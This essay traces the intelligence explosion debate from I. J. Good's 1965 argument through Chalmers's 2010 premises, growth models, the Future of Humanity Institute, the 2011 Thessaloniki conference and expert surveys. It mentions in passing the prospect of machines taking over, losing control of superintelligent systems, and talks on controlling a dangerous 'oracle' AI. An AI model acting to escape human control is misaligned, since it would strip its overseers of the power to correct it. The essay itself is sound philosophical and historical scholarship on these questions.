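# The intelligence explosion debate and its standing in academic philosophy

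## What an intelligence explosion is

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise of machine intelligence far past the human level, in which each generation of machines designs a better one. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965, and science fiction writers and futurists later popularized it as "the singularity". For several decades people argued about it mostly on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops outside universities.

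In October 2011 the philosopher Vincent Müller held a conference, PT-AI, on the theory of artificial intelligence in Thessaloniki. His report on it, *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence, 3–4 October* (2011), mentions "a move towards respectability for a discussion of 'singularity'" and names four people in connection with it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus saw no reason to think that AI research was getting any closer to human-level machines. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had made the case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of this century in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). His colleague Anders Sandberg had compared mathematical models of the possible paths in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009). The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy writes about the dangers of superhuman AI and the limits on what it could become. PT-AI's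 *Program* (2011) lists his talks on the "Singularity Paradox" and on safety engineering.

Müller's remark is about the discussion of the idea. A subject becomes respectable when serious people argue over it, and some of them may think the idea is false, as Dreyfus did. We therefore need to find out both whether philosophers now treat the argument as a proper subject and whether they think an intelligence explosion is likely. Evidence on the first question does little to answer the second.

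### Good's argument

Good had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War. Much of his 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, is a theory of how the brain works and how artificial neural circuitry might work the same way. The argument for an explosion takes up only a few sentences.

Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concludes that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need to make, on the condition that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it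 under control". Many later writers cut this condition when they quote the passage, but *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, gives it in full.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers supplies the missing explanation of why the machine should be able to improve on itself, and not only on human work. If the machine is a better designer than any human, then the best machine it can design is better than the best machine humans can design. Humans designed this machine, so it is no better than the best machine humans can design. It can therefore design something better than itself. The next machine is better than its maker, just as the first was better than us, so the reasoning repeats. If every machine does what it is capable of doing, the result is a series of ever more intelligent machines.

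Up to this point the argument is close to a matter of definition. The step containing the word "unquestionably" is not true by definition, because a series can rise forever without exploding. Chalmers gives an example: a 10% gain in intelligence makes possible a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in this series is better than its maker, as Good requires, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

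Later critics have challenged the word "unquestionably". In a 2018 post on the blog of Princeton's centre for information technology policy (CITP), Ed Felten compared machine design with computer chess. Over more than thirty years, the computing power behind chess programs grew exponentially and the algorithms improved at a similar pace, yet the programs' Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, rose roughly linearly. If designing machines is like playing chess, exponential improvement in the designer brings only linear improvement in the designs, and machine intelligence would grow only slightly faster than linearly. Felten finds this very plausible but does not claim to know it. However, a fixed gap in Elo points corresponds to a fixed ratio in the odds of winning, so a steady rise in rating is also an exponential rise in the odds of beating an opponent whose strength stays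 the same. Progress in chess therefore looks linear or exponential depending on which measure is used. The example still shows that "unquestionably" is too strong, because Felten needs only a real possibility that no explosion would follow.

Good was less certain about the rest of the story than his famous sentence suggests. Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a human baby, then, for a little more money, that of a baby Newton. They would teach this machine how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. There would then "unquestionably be an explosive development in science". According to a note, "explosive" meant far faster than anything that had occurred before in any science, which is a much weaker claim than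 that intelligence would grow without limit. Good also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that it does not. A brain with too many neurons, he added, might become impossible to organise. His guess for the date was 1978, but by 1965 he had moved it to some time before the end of the century.

### Three senses of "singularity"

The word "singularity" has caused a lot of confusion. The novelist Vernor Vinge introduced it in 1983 and spread it with an essay in 1993, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made it widely known in 2005. Sandberg found nine meanings in the literature, some of them hard to reconcile. Some writers use it for the point at which technological change becomes too fast to predict, while others mean nearly the opposite of an explosion, the point on an S-shaped curve at which growth begins to slow.

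Chalmers distinguishes three senses of "singularity". In a loose sense, it is any period in which ever faster technological change leads to unpredictable consequences. In a very strict sense, it is a moment at which speed and intelligence become infinite. Chalmers regards an intermediate sense as the core one, the process Good described in which machines build better machines that build better machines. This process may or may not involve faster and faster hardware, and it does not require infinite speed or intelligence. From here on, "singularity" has this core sense.

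The choice of sense matters because the strict one is so easy to refute. Physics very probably forbids infinite intelligence, and if it does, a singularity in the strict sense will not happen. Sandberg complains that people have dismissed the whole subject on this ground, although few if any of the writers he surveyed find infinite progress plausible. The loose sense, by contrast, is so easy to accept that someone could do so solely on the evidence of the last two centuries and still believe that no machine will ever design a better machine unaided.

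### How fast is explosive?

Much of the dispute is about whether intelligence would grow linearly, exponentially or hyperbolically. These terms assume that intelligence can be measured as a number, which we will grant for now. Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year, so the doubling time stays constant. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks, and the curve approaches infinity at a definite date. Mathematicians also call that date a singularity, which is the source of the term's strict sense.

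One equation can produce all of these shapes, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, sets out:

dA/dt = kAʳ

Here A is the AI system's capability, dA/dt is the rate at which it improves, k is a constant, and the exponent r measures how strongly capability feeds back into progress. When r is 0, there is no feedback, and growth is linear. When r is 1, a system twice as capable improves twice as fast, and growth is exponential. When r is above 1, a system twice as capable improves more than twice as fast, and growth is hyperbolic.

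Chalmers counts a machine as superintelligent if it is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Other proponents speak of two or three orders of magnitude above the human level. A thousandfold increase is therefore a fair measure of the growth required. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the intelligence explosion idea, uses this measure in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) to show that exponential growth can be quite slow. The middle two rows of the table are his examples, and the others are calculated the same way.

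| Shape of growth | Rule | Time to a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Adds the starting amount every two years | About 2,000 years |
| Exponential | Rises 2% a year | Almost 350 years |
| Exponential | Doubles every two years | 20 years |
| Hyperbolic | Doubles in two years, then in one, then in six months, and so on | Just under 4 years |

In the last row, the doubling times add up to 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, a sum that never exceeds four years. The first ten doublings, enough for the thousandfold rise, take about a day and a half less than four years. The infinitely many later doublings would all have to happen in that day and a half.

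The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an argument for this pattern in 1985, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky put it briefly in 1996. Suppose that doubling the speed of computers takes two years of work by their designers. Once the designers are themselves programs running on those computers, each doubling makes them think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion. It is logically independent of Good's intelligence explosion, since a machine could become faster without becoming cleverer, or cleverer without becoming faster. He then combines the two. If each generation is twice as fast as the last and also 10% more intelligent, both speed and intelligence pass every finite level within four years.

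If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, a thousandfold rise in intelligence takes 73 generations. The seventy-third would have to design and build its successor's hardware in about thirteen millionths of a billionth of a second, in which time light travels four thousandths of a millimetre. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics rule out an infinite explosion. He claims only that the process might carry speed and intelligence to the limits of what is physically possible, and that human brains are probably nowhere near those limits.

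The example also shows why it matters how long one pass around the loop takes, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the generation time. If that time cannot fall below some fixed length, the curve never reaches infinity at a finite date, however large the improvement on each pass. Growth could still be faster than exponential for a while.

Extending any of these curves far beyond the data is risky. In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of human population growth and calculated that, if the pattern continued, the population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth sped up for much of the twentieth century but then slowed, and Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. He concludes that proponents of an intelligence explosion must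 give reasons to expect rapid growth to continue across several orders of magnitude, not just show that it is happening now. This seems right, though a curve that eventually fails may still be accurate over the range that matters. If machine intelligence followed a hyperbola up to a thousand times the human level and then flattened, the flattening would come too late to make much difference to us.

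Bostrom calls the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence a takeoff and classifies takeoffs by how long they last, regardless of the shape of the curve. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. By this standard, a doubling every two years produces a slow takeoff of two decades, and even the shrinking doubling times in the table produce only a moderate one.

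### Where the argument can fail

Good's argument turns on four questions, and someone who rejects the conclusion needs a negative answer to only one of them. Can machines reach the human level? If Dreyfus was right to see no progress towards it, the process that Good described probably never starts. (Chalmers notes one exception: a less intelligent system could begin the climb if it happened to be good at improving itself.)

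Even if machines can make better machines, intelligence may have a limit not far above the human level. The philosopher John Danaher includes a limit in his definition of an intelligence explosion in Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Singularity* (2012), where each machine makes a better one only "up to some limit of intelligence or resources". He treats the view that machines will overtake us but no explosion will follow as a separate, coherent position.

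Chalmers considers the most crucial assumption in the argument to be that each improvement in intelligence makes possible another of similar size. If this is false, successive gains could shrink, for example from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, and intelligence would level off.

How long people have to respond depends on how long each pass through the loop takes. Suppose each pass reliably yields a 10% improvement, so that a thousandfold rise takes 73 passes. If a pass takes a year, people have 73 years to respond, but if it takes a week, they have less than a year and a half.

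## How the idea reached academic philosophy, 1965 to 2016

### Forty-five years outside philosophy

Few academics noticed Good's argument in 1965, and the discussion that Vinge and Kurzweil later prompted stayed largely outside universities. The Singularity Institute, an independent organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, ran workshops on the subject. In 2010, Chalmers could list only a few academic exceptions, among them Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and the roboticist Hans Moravec. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had also organised symposia on superintelligent machines at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000.

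Chalmers suggests that the "highly speculative flavor" of the idea may have put academics off. His own history fits this. He began thinking about an intelligence explosion in the early 1990s, as a graduate student in Hofstadter's laboratory, and defended the possibility on Australian television in 1996, but did not publish his article on it until 2010.

Speculation alone does not usually deter philosophers, though. They have written at length about brains in vats and about exact physical copies of people that have no consciousness. They may have treated the singularity differently because, unlike those scenarios, it was a prediction, and its proponents gave dates. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030. In 1996, Yudkowsky expected a singularity by 2021, an estimate he later dropped.

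Philosophers who wrote about AI were also busy with an earlier question. The classical debates, according to Müller's *Introduction* (2012) to a journal issue on the philosophy of AI, were about whether AI is possible at all. Someone who thought that machines could never think, or could only imitate thinking, had little reason to ask what they would design next. (This is too quick, since a machine that merely imitated a brilliant engineer could still produce the designs.)

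Many AI researchers doubted that machines would reach human-level intelligence soon enough to be worth planning for. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) report a vote at a 2006 conference on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and another 50 chose "never". But the idea that machines might take over was familiar in the field long before then. In a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, about half of those who answered a question on the risk of a takeover called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

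In 2008, Eric Horvitz, president of the field's main professional body, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, almost all of them computer scientists. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" and about any large-scale loss of control over machines. The panel suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. Horvitz and Selman remark that AI scientists found the pace of their field somewhat disappointing, but they otherwise give almost none of the panel's reasoning, so it is hard to tell which step of Good's argument the panel rejected. Some members still wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" properly,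 which they thought would also help in judging how likely one was.

### Chalmers's article and the replies to it

Chalmers was already famous for his work on consciousness when he spoke at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a Singularity Institute conference in New York. He gave talks on the subject at several universities over the following months, and published his article in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2010. He did not claim to have invented its main ideas. He wanted to bring them to the attention of philosophers and scientists, and to set them out as premises and conclusions so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false.

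The journal then invited others to answer Chalmers. Its guest editor, Uziel Awret, recalls in his *Introduction* (2012) that he and Chalmers agreed on a special issue at a party at the end of the 2010 Tucson conference on consciousness. They received enough commentaries, some invited and some submitted, to fill two issues.

In his reply to the 26 articles, Chalmers sorted all but one by their attitude to an intelligence explosion. The table applies his classification to the 28 authors and groups them by the professions he gives.

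| Authors | Think it likely | Sympathetic | Mildly sceptical | Wholly sceptical | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic philosophers (9) | 0 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| AI researchers (8) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Others (11) | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

None of the philosophers thought an intelligence explosion likely. Five discussed it sympathetically, Daniel Dennett and Jesse Prinz were mildly sceptical, and Selmer Bringsjord rejected it outright. The sample is small and consists of people who had agreed or offered to write about the subject, so the table doesn't show what philosophers in general believed.

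Only three of the nine philosophers (Bostrom, Bringsjord and Prinz) wrote mainly about whether human-level AI or an intelligence explosion would happen. Five wrote mainly about consciousness or personal identity, which Chalmers had discussed at length in connection with uploading (transferring a human mind to a computer). Philosophers of mind had worked on such questions for decades. Many of them seem to have taken up the singularity because Chalmers had connected it with problems they were already studying.

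Chalmers had hoped to make sceptics name a premise they rejected, and he called the result "partially successful". Three of the seven wholehearted sceptics engaged with his arguments in detail. Two authors objected to the choice of topic. The computer scientist Drew McDermott thought environmental catastrophe and nuclear war were more important, and Dennett thought our dependence on the internet was. Chalmers replied that if there is even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it now, which would leave plenty of others to think about the environment. One can accept this reply without believing that a singularity is at all likely, but a critic who thinks Good's argument fails at a specific step may not grant even the 1% chance it requires.

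In 2012 the academic publisher Springer also published *Singularity Hypotheses*, a book of essays edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues. The editors explained on the book's website that many speculative forecasts had cast doubt on the subject's scientific rigour, so they had invited peer-reviewed essays and commentaries. Several essays are accompanied by a critic's response. Hanson, for instance, replies to a paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon on the evidence for an intelligence explosion. The book also has a section for sceptics, with chapters called "Why the Singularity Cannot Happen" and "Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic" (based on faith rather than reason).

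The same part included a 2012 version of Horvitz and Selman's report on the AAAI panel, with a response by the AI researcher Itamar Arel. Arel read the report as reflecting the field's disappointment that no breakthrough had come. Arel thought that one might still come in the not so distant future, and that dismissing the possibility of human-level machines could prove a historic mistake.

The AI researcher Marcus Hutter, in an endorsement on the publisher's page for *Singularity Hypotheses*, wrote that the singularity had finally become a "socially, philosophically, and scientifically acceptable topic". Hutter was one of the four authors whom Chalmers had counted as wholehearted supporters, and endorsements are meant to sell books. The book's contents list is better evidence that the topic had become acceptable, because it shows that critics also thought the subject worth a chapter.

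### The Future of Humanity Institute

Many of these people had dealings with the Future of Humanity Institute, a small institute at Oxford. Bostrom founded it in 2005 with money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who gave the university over £70 million that year. The institute's small share was enough to pay a few people for three years, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*.

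AI was not the Future of Humanity Institute's main subject at first. Much of its early work was on the ethics of human enhancement, which a European Union grant supported. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that the institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and that they felt strongly constrained to write "academically legible" papers, sometimes on less relevant topics that brought in funding. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risks, the dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The chapter on AI grew until it became the whole book.

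By then the institute was holding events on the subject. According to an event notice, the Oxford Martin School's *Lecture* (2010), it jointly organised the talk Chalmers gave in Oxford in May 2010. In January 2011 it held a four-day conference on intelligence, where Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Demis Hassabis, a founder of the new AI company DeepMind, spoke on the same afternoon (Future of Humanity Institute, 2011). The last day was a workshop on the intelligence explosion, for which everyone had to read about 125 pages of Bostrom's manuscript in advance. Prinz and another philosopher, Barry Dainton, spoke about consciousness on the first day, and both later wrote for the 2012 symposium.

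The institute was part of a philosophy faculty, but the philosophers around it may not have respected it much. Sandberg writes that many of its topics "once elicited sneers of derision". Ough quotes an Oxford academic from another department who had the impression that the philosophers "didn't have much regard for it", though this is only one person's second-hand account.

### The conference in Thessaloniki

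Müller's conference took place less than nine months after the Oxford workshop, at Anatolia College in Thessaloniki, where he was a professor of philosophy. Müller reports 52 speakers and "a rigorous double blind reviewing procedure", in which authors and referees do not know each other's names. The programme lists three keynotes, ten invited talks and 39 shorter section talks. Presumably only the section talks were blind reviewed, since the organisers had chosen the other speakers themselves.

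Dreyfus opened the conference with an hour-long keynote, "Are we there yet? And is it what we expected?" He warned of a "first step fallacy", the belief that after one successful step in AI the remaining steps are straight ahead and feasible. Bostrom's invited talk, "Superintelligence: The Control Problem", had the same title as his January talk in Oxford. Sandberg gave a half-hour talk on whether it is feasible to emulate a whole human brain on a computer.

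Yampolskiy's "What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?" was about an oddity in the common fear of superintelligent machines. People expect such a machine to be vastly more intelligent than we are, yet worry that it will be too stupid to have common sense and will misunderstand simple requests that any child would understand.

Judging by their subjects, none of the four set out to defend Good's claim that better machines would lead to an explosion. Dreyfus doubted that AI was near the human level, Sandberg examined one way of reaching it, and Bostrom and Yampolskiy asked what to do about superintelligent machines. The singularity was a minor theme of the conference. Going by the titles, at most six of the 52 talks had much to do with it: these four, a second talk by Yampolskiy, and one by Stuart Armstrong on controlling a dangerous "oracle" AI. According to Müller, much of the discussion was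 about what should replace the theory that thinking is manipulating symbols by computation.

The conference papers came out in two places in 2012. Müller's special issue of *Minds and Machines*, *Theory and Philosophy of AI* (2012), has Bostrom's paper on the goals of intelligent machines directly before Dreyfus's "A History of First Step Fallacies". Sandberg's paper and both of Yampolskiy's are in a separate book, *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, in which Müller (2012) explains that referees judged the papers twice, first as anonymous long abstracts and then in full. This refereeing is probably the best evidence of respectability to come out of the conference. Bostrom's invitation reflects Müller's opinion of the subject, whereas Yampolskiy's papers also had to satisfy referees who, at the first stage, did not know whose work they were reading.

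Müller took part in the change as well as observing it. He organised the conference and held a James Martin fellowship at Oxford. One of the sponsors was Oxford's programme on the impacts of future technology, which also gave Bostrom's institute its second major round of funding. Sandberg later described Müller as a key member of the institute's team, responsible for much of the success of its AI conferences. Bostrom, Sandberg and Armstrong, all from the institute, gave three of the six talks on the singularity. Müller disclosed his Oxford post and the sponsors in his report, where he also admitted that "organizers see little of their own conferences".

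In the 2012 introduction to the journal issue, Müller wrote of "the now acceptable notion of the 'singular' event of machines surpassing human intelligence". In *New developments in the philosophy of AI* (2016), an essay dated February 2015, he called the long-term risks of AI "a worthy concern" and noted that academics had only recently begun to discuss them.

Müller's three remarks are about different subjects, although read in order they sound like growing confidence in one idea. In 2011 he was writing about discussion of the singularity, in 2012 about machines surpassing us, and in 2015 about risk. Machines could surpass us through decades of ordinary human research, without any explosion, and they could be dangerous without surpassing us in everything. A philosopher could therefore agree with Müller's 2015 remark and still think Good was wrong.

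Some outside evidence also supports the 2015 essay. When Dennett arrived in Oxford for the second PT-AI conference in September 2013, he wrote on Twitter that AI was "getting interesting again". The following year AAAI, whose panel had wanted to reassure the public in 2009, invited Müller to speak on "What's Hot in the Philosophy of AI?", and its president had by then made ethics an official topic of concern. However, Dennett was writing about the field as a whole and AAAI was concerned with AI's effects on society; neither had come to accept the idea of an intelligence explosion.

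### Bostrom's book and the expert survey

Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014, and it became a bestseller. Elon Musk and Bill Gates publicly praised it, and Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, thought it was the best thing he had seen on the risks of AI. In October 2015, Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee. The book introduced the possibility of an intelligence explosion to many people who had never heard of Good.

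Most of this early praise came from the technology industry, so it is better evidence of the book's fame than of its standing among philosophers. Ough does repeat a report that Derek Parfit, one of the most influential moral philosophers of the period, thought the book a "work of importance", but Parfit knew Bostrom, who had lodged in his house. The institute's income rose substantially after the book. Its new grants included €2 million from the European Research Council, an academic funder, but that grant was for research on decisions under uncertainty.

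While finishing the book, Bostrom worked with Müller on a survey to find out how opinion was distributed, since some people worried about superintelligence and others regarded it as science fiction. In 2012 and 2013 they sent a short questionnaire to four groups: attendees of the Thessaloniki conference, attendees of two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most cited authors in AI. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, which is close to what we have called human-level AI. The table gives each group's median answers.

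| Group | Replies | Year by which human-level AI is 50% likely | Chance of superintelligence within 2 years after that level | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thessaloniki conference | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 10% | 60% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 5% | 55% |
| Most cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 10% | 75% |

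Across all respondents, the median date was 2022 for a 10% chance of human-level AI and 2075 for a 90% chance. These figures exclude respondents who answered "never", as 4% did for the 50% question and 16.5% did for the 90% question.

The 75% in the bottom row became one of the survey's best-known results, but it depends heavily on who answered. Among the most cited authors, the figure was 50%. People from the AGI conferences, who had attended because they took general machine intelligence seriously, supplied 42% of the replies. The survey's first two groups came from events that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, and had by far the highest response rates.

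Dreyfus refused to take part, writing, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom worried that other sceptics had stayed away for the same reason, so they picked 28 people who had not replied and pressed them to answer, but only three did. Those three responses gave no sign that sceptics had stayed away, though Müller and Bostrom admit that three people are too few to be sure.

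The survey also asked only how soon machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions, not whether they would get there by Good's mechanism. Someone who expected human researchers to reach that point through 25 years of steady work would have given a high probability for 30 years, and so would someone who expected machines to improve themselves. The two-year question comes closer to testing belief in an explosion, and the median answer to it was only 10%.

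The survey is even weaker evidence about philosophers, because only 20 respondents gave philosophy as their main discipline. It was important because people used it to justify research. Müller and Bostrom argued that if experts thought superintelligence likely within decades and quite possibly bad for humanity, that was reason enough to study it, and Müller repeated the argument in his 2015 essay. A larger survey in 2016, which AI Impacts helped to run, found a different median date, 2057, on the most similar question.

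### Why the change happened

The evidence is clearest for institutions and money. By Sandberg's figures, the Oxford Martin School, which James Martin's gift had created, provided 60% of the Future of Humanity Institute's funding between 2005 and 2016. A reinsurance company and private donors each provided 20%. This money paid for people who organised workshops, wrote Bostrom's book and ran the survey, and most of it did not depend on persuading a panel of philosophers that the subject was worthwhile. Funding cannot be the whole explanation, because the institute had existed for about five years before AI became its main subject, and no grant required Dreyfus to travel to Thessaloniki or Dennett to write an article.

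There is good but narrower evidence of Chalmers's influence. The symposium was a response to his article, and its editor, Awret, writes that the subject had been less popular with philosophers until recently. The summary of a later reprint credits the article with encouraging philosophers of mind to take the singularity more seriously. Such a summary would be expected to say this, but the claim is consistent with the list of contributors. But Chalmers was not on the programme in Thessaloniki, and Bostrom had begun his book before the article came out. Philosophers would probably have encountered the idea within a few years anyway, though perhaps as a question about risk rather than about the mind.

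It is harder to say how much of his influence came from his reputation and how much from his clearly stated premises. If the premises had been decisive, we would expect critics to target them, but four of the seven firmest critics did not. The clarity may have mattered more to later writers, who could attack one step without first reconstructing the argument.

Müller pointed to technical progress. In 2012 he wrote that "continued technical success has left an impression" and that people were therefore more likely to discuss human-level AI as a real possibility, and in 2015 he again cited much more impressive technology. Technical progress explains the interest of 2014 and 2015 much better than it explains how philosophers came to the subject in 2010. The AAAI panel recorded disappointment in 2009, and Chalmers wrote in 2010 that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms for human-level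 AI and that he would be surprised to see it within three decades. Even in 2012, Arel described deep learning, the method behind nearly all of today's leading systems, as a "niche".

The turn towards ethics and risk made it easier to discuss the singularity without believing in it. Müller had already observed in his report on Thessaloniki that the ethics of AI was becoming more urgent "whether or not AI is ultimately 'possible'". The talks by Bostrom, Yampolskiy and Armstrong on his programme were all about keeping machines safe. In the 2012 symposium, however, only three of the 26 articles were mainly about how to bring about a good outcome, while about twelve were about whether human-level AI or a singularity would happen at all. Questions about the mind seem to have drawn philosophers in at first, and questions about risk became prominent a few years later. Müller expected in 2015 that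 philosophers debating risk would have to return to the older questions, because nobody can say much about what superintelligent machines would do without a view on what can be built and how it would think.

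## Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

The 2010 version of Good's argument by Chalmers has three premises and a conclusion. In his notation, AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is a superintelligence. The argument runs:

1. Equivalence premise: there will be AI (before long, absent defeaters).
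2. Extension premise: if there is AI, there will be AI+ (soon after, absent defeaters).
3. Amplification premise: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ (soon after, absent defeaters).
4. Conclusion: there will be AI++ (before too long, absent defeaters).

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. "Before too long" is the sum of one "before long" and two "soon afters", so it also means within centuries, with perhaps one century more. He chose these spans to be conservative. He thought it reasonable to expect the later steps within years, and he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one half.

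With spans this long, the conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a superintelligence is a hundred times as intelligent as a human and the step from AI+ to AI++ takes thirty years. Even if that step covers the whole hundredfold rise, intelligence needs to grow by only about 17% a year, doubling every four and a half years. This is a slow takeoff on Bostrom's scale. Someone could accept all three premises and still think people will have decades to respond.

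Hanson objected that the conclusion is too weak to matter. Average IQ scores rise by about three points a decade (the Flynn effect), and human culture also develops, so Hanson argued that we would eventually reach AI++ without machines. Chalmers replied in 2012 that three points a decade comes to only 90 points in 300 years, which is AI+ at best, and that cultural growth has taken roughly 100,000 years to produce an increase of the size he means.

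A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Examples include nuclear war, a ban on research, and lack of interest. The definition is deliberately narrow because if it covered anything that prevents a singularity, the conclusion would be the trivial claim that there will be a singularity unless something prevents one. With the narrow definition, the argument is about what people and machines are able to do and leaves open whether they will do it.

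### Human-level AI

Chalmers gives two arguments for the equivalence premise, either of which would be enough if sound. The emulation argument starts from the claim that the brain, like every other organ, is a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts interact according to laws. If so, people should eventually be able to emulate it by simulating its internal processes closely enough to roughly reproduce its behavior. The result would count as human-level AI. The evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce intelligence too, and much faster.

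Most of the classic objections to AI do not apply to the premise as Chalmers words it. Dreyfus denied that the brain works by applying rules to symbols, but the premise does not require AI to work that way, or even to be a computer. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block argued that a machine could behave like a person without having a mind. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, because a machine that acted superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. The objection he considers most important is that something nonphysical affects what the brain does and that nobody could emulate it. He sees little evidence for this but leaves the question open.

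By 2012 Chalmers trusted the evolutionary argument less. Bostrom and Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, had pointed out in their commentary that any creature that wonders how hard it is for intelligence to evolve must live somewhere it did evolve, however rare such places are. Our own existence is therefore poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Chalmers agreed that octopuses, whose intelligence evolved separately from ours, are better evidence, but he still gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role and relied mainly on emulation.

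Sandberg and Bostrom had suggested in a report that emulation might be possible within decades. Chalmers was a little sceptical. He expected scientists to be able to simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well by the end of this century. He allowed another century for the rest of the brain's relevant structure and a third for the body and its surroundings. He admitted these were "seat-of-the-pants estimates", but the premise allows centuries.

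### From human-level AI to AI+

Whether human-level AI leads to more intelligent AI, which Chalmers calls AI+, depends on the method people use to create the human-level AI. He calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it and the improved version yields more intelligent systems. If an extendible method produces human-level AI, AI+ should follow soon after, almost by definition, so the only open question is whether the method will be extendible.

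People can already produce human-level intelligence reliably by having children. This method is not extendible, because improving ordinary reproduction does not produce more intelligent children, though genetic engineering might change this. Brain emulation has a similar defect, since making an accurate emulation more accurate gives only a better copy of the same brain. By contrast, almost every program that people have written can be improved. Engineers can also improve a learning algorithm and train it for longer, or refine the procedure they use to evolve artificial systems.

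The first two premises are in some tension. By 2012 Chalmers's main reason for expecting human-level AI was emulation, which is not extendible, and he now relied less on artificial evolution, which is. His original article suggests that emulation could still help researchers find an extendible method. Emulated brains could run on faster hardware or in large clusters, and scientists could modify them and learn from them how thinking works. This is plausible, but it makes the arrival of AI+ depend on whether that research succeeds. The tension matters less if human-level AI comes from machine learning, which he counts as extendible.

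An opponent could still say that humans are already about as intelligent as anything can be, or that our ability to create intelligence stops at exactly our own level. Chalmers finds neither claim very plausible. McDermott objected that nobody can extend a method without limit. Chalmers replied that one small extension is enough to get from AI to AI+, and that more intelligent machines would probably invent new methods.

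People might also reach AI+ by improving themselves, for example with drugs, surgery or brain implants. Chalmers counts people with sufficiently powerful implants as AI+. He expects this route to be at most the first stage of an explosion, because biological brains are slow and their structure probably limits how far anyone can improve them.

### From AI+ to superintelligence

Chalmers supports the amplification premise with what is essentially Good's argument, recast as a mathematical induction, a proof in which each step leads to the next. He supposes that the first AI+, AI₁, is δ times as intelligent as its maker, AI₀, where δ is greater than 1. If design ability increases in proportion to intelligence, AI₁ can design a machine δ times as intelligent as the best AI₀ could design, and so at least δ times as intelligent as AI₁ itself. This machine, AI₂, can design AI₃ in the same way, and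 so on until the series reaches AI++.

Almost all of this is definition and logic. The one substantial assumption is the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis only has to be true of some type of machine that we can build, and only until that type reaches superintelligence.

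If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, a hundredfold rise takes 49 generations. Over a hundred generations, a gain of about 4.7% each time would be enough. The table shows how much the total rise depends on whether the gains stay the same size. Every row starts with a gain of 10%.

| Gains in successive generations | Generations to a tenfold rise | Generations to a hundredfold rise | Ceiling |
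|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 25 | 49 | None |
| The same amount every time (a tenth of the starting level) | 90 | 990 | None |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on (10% divided by the number of the generation) | About 6 billion | About 60 billion billion | None |
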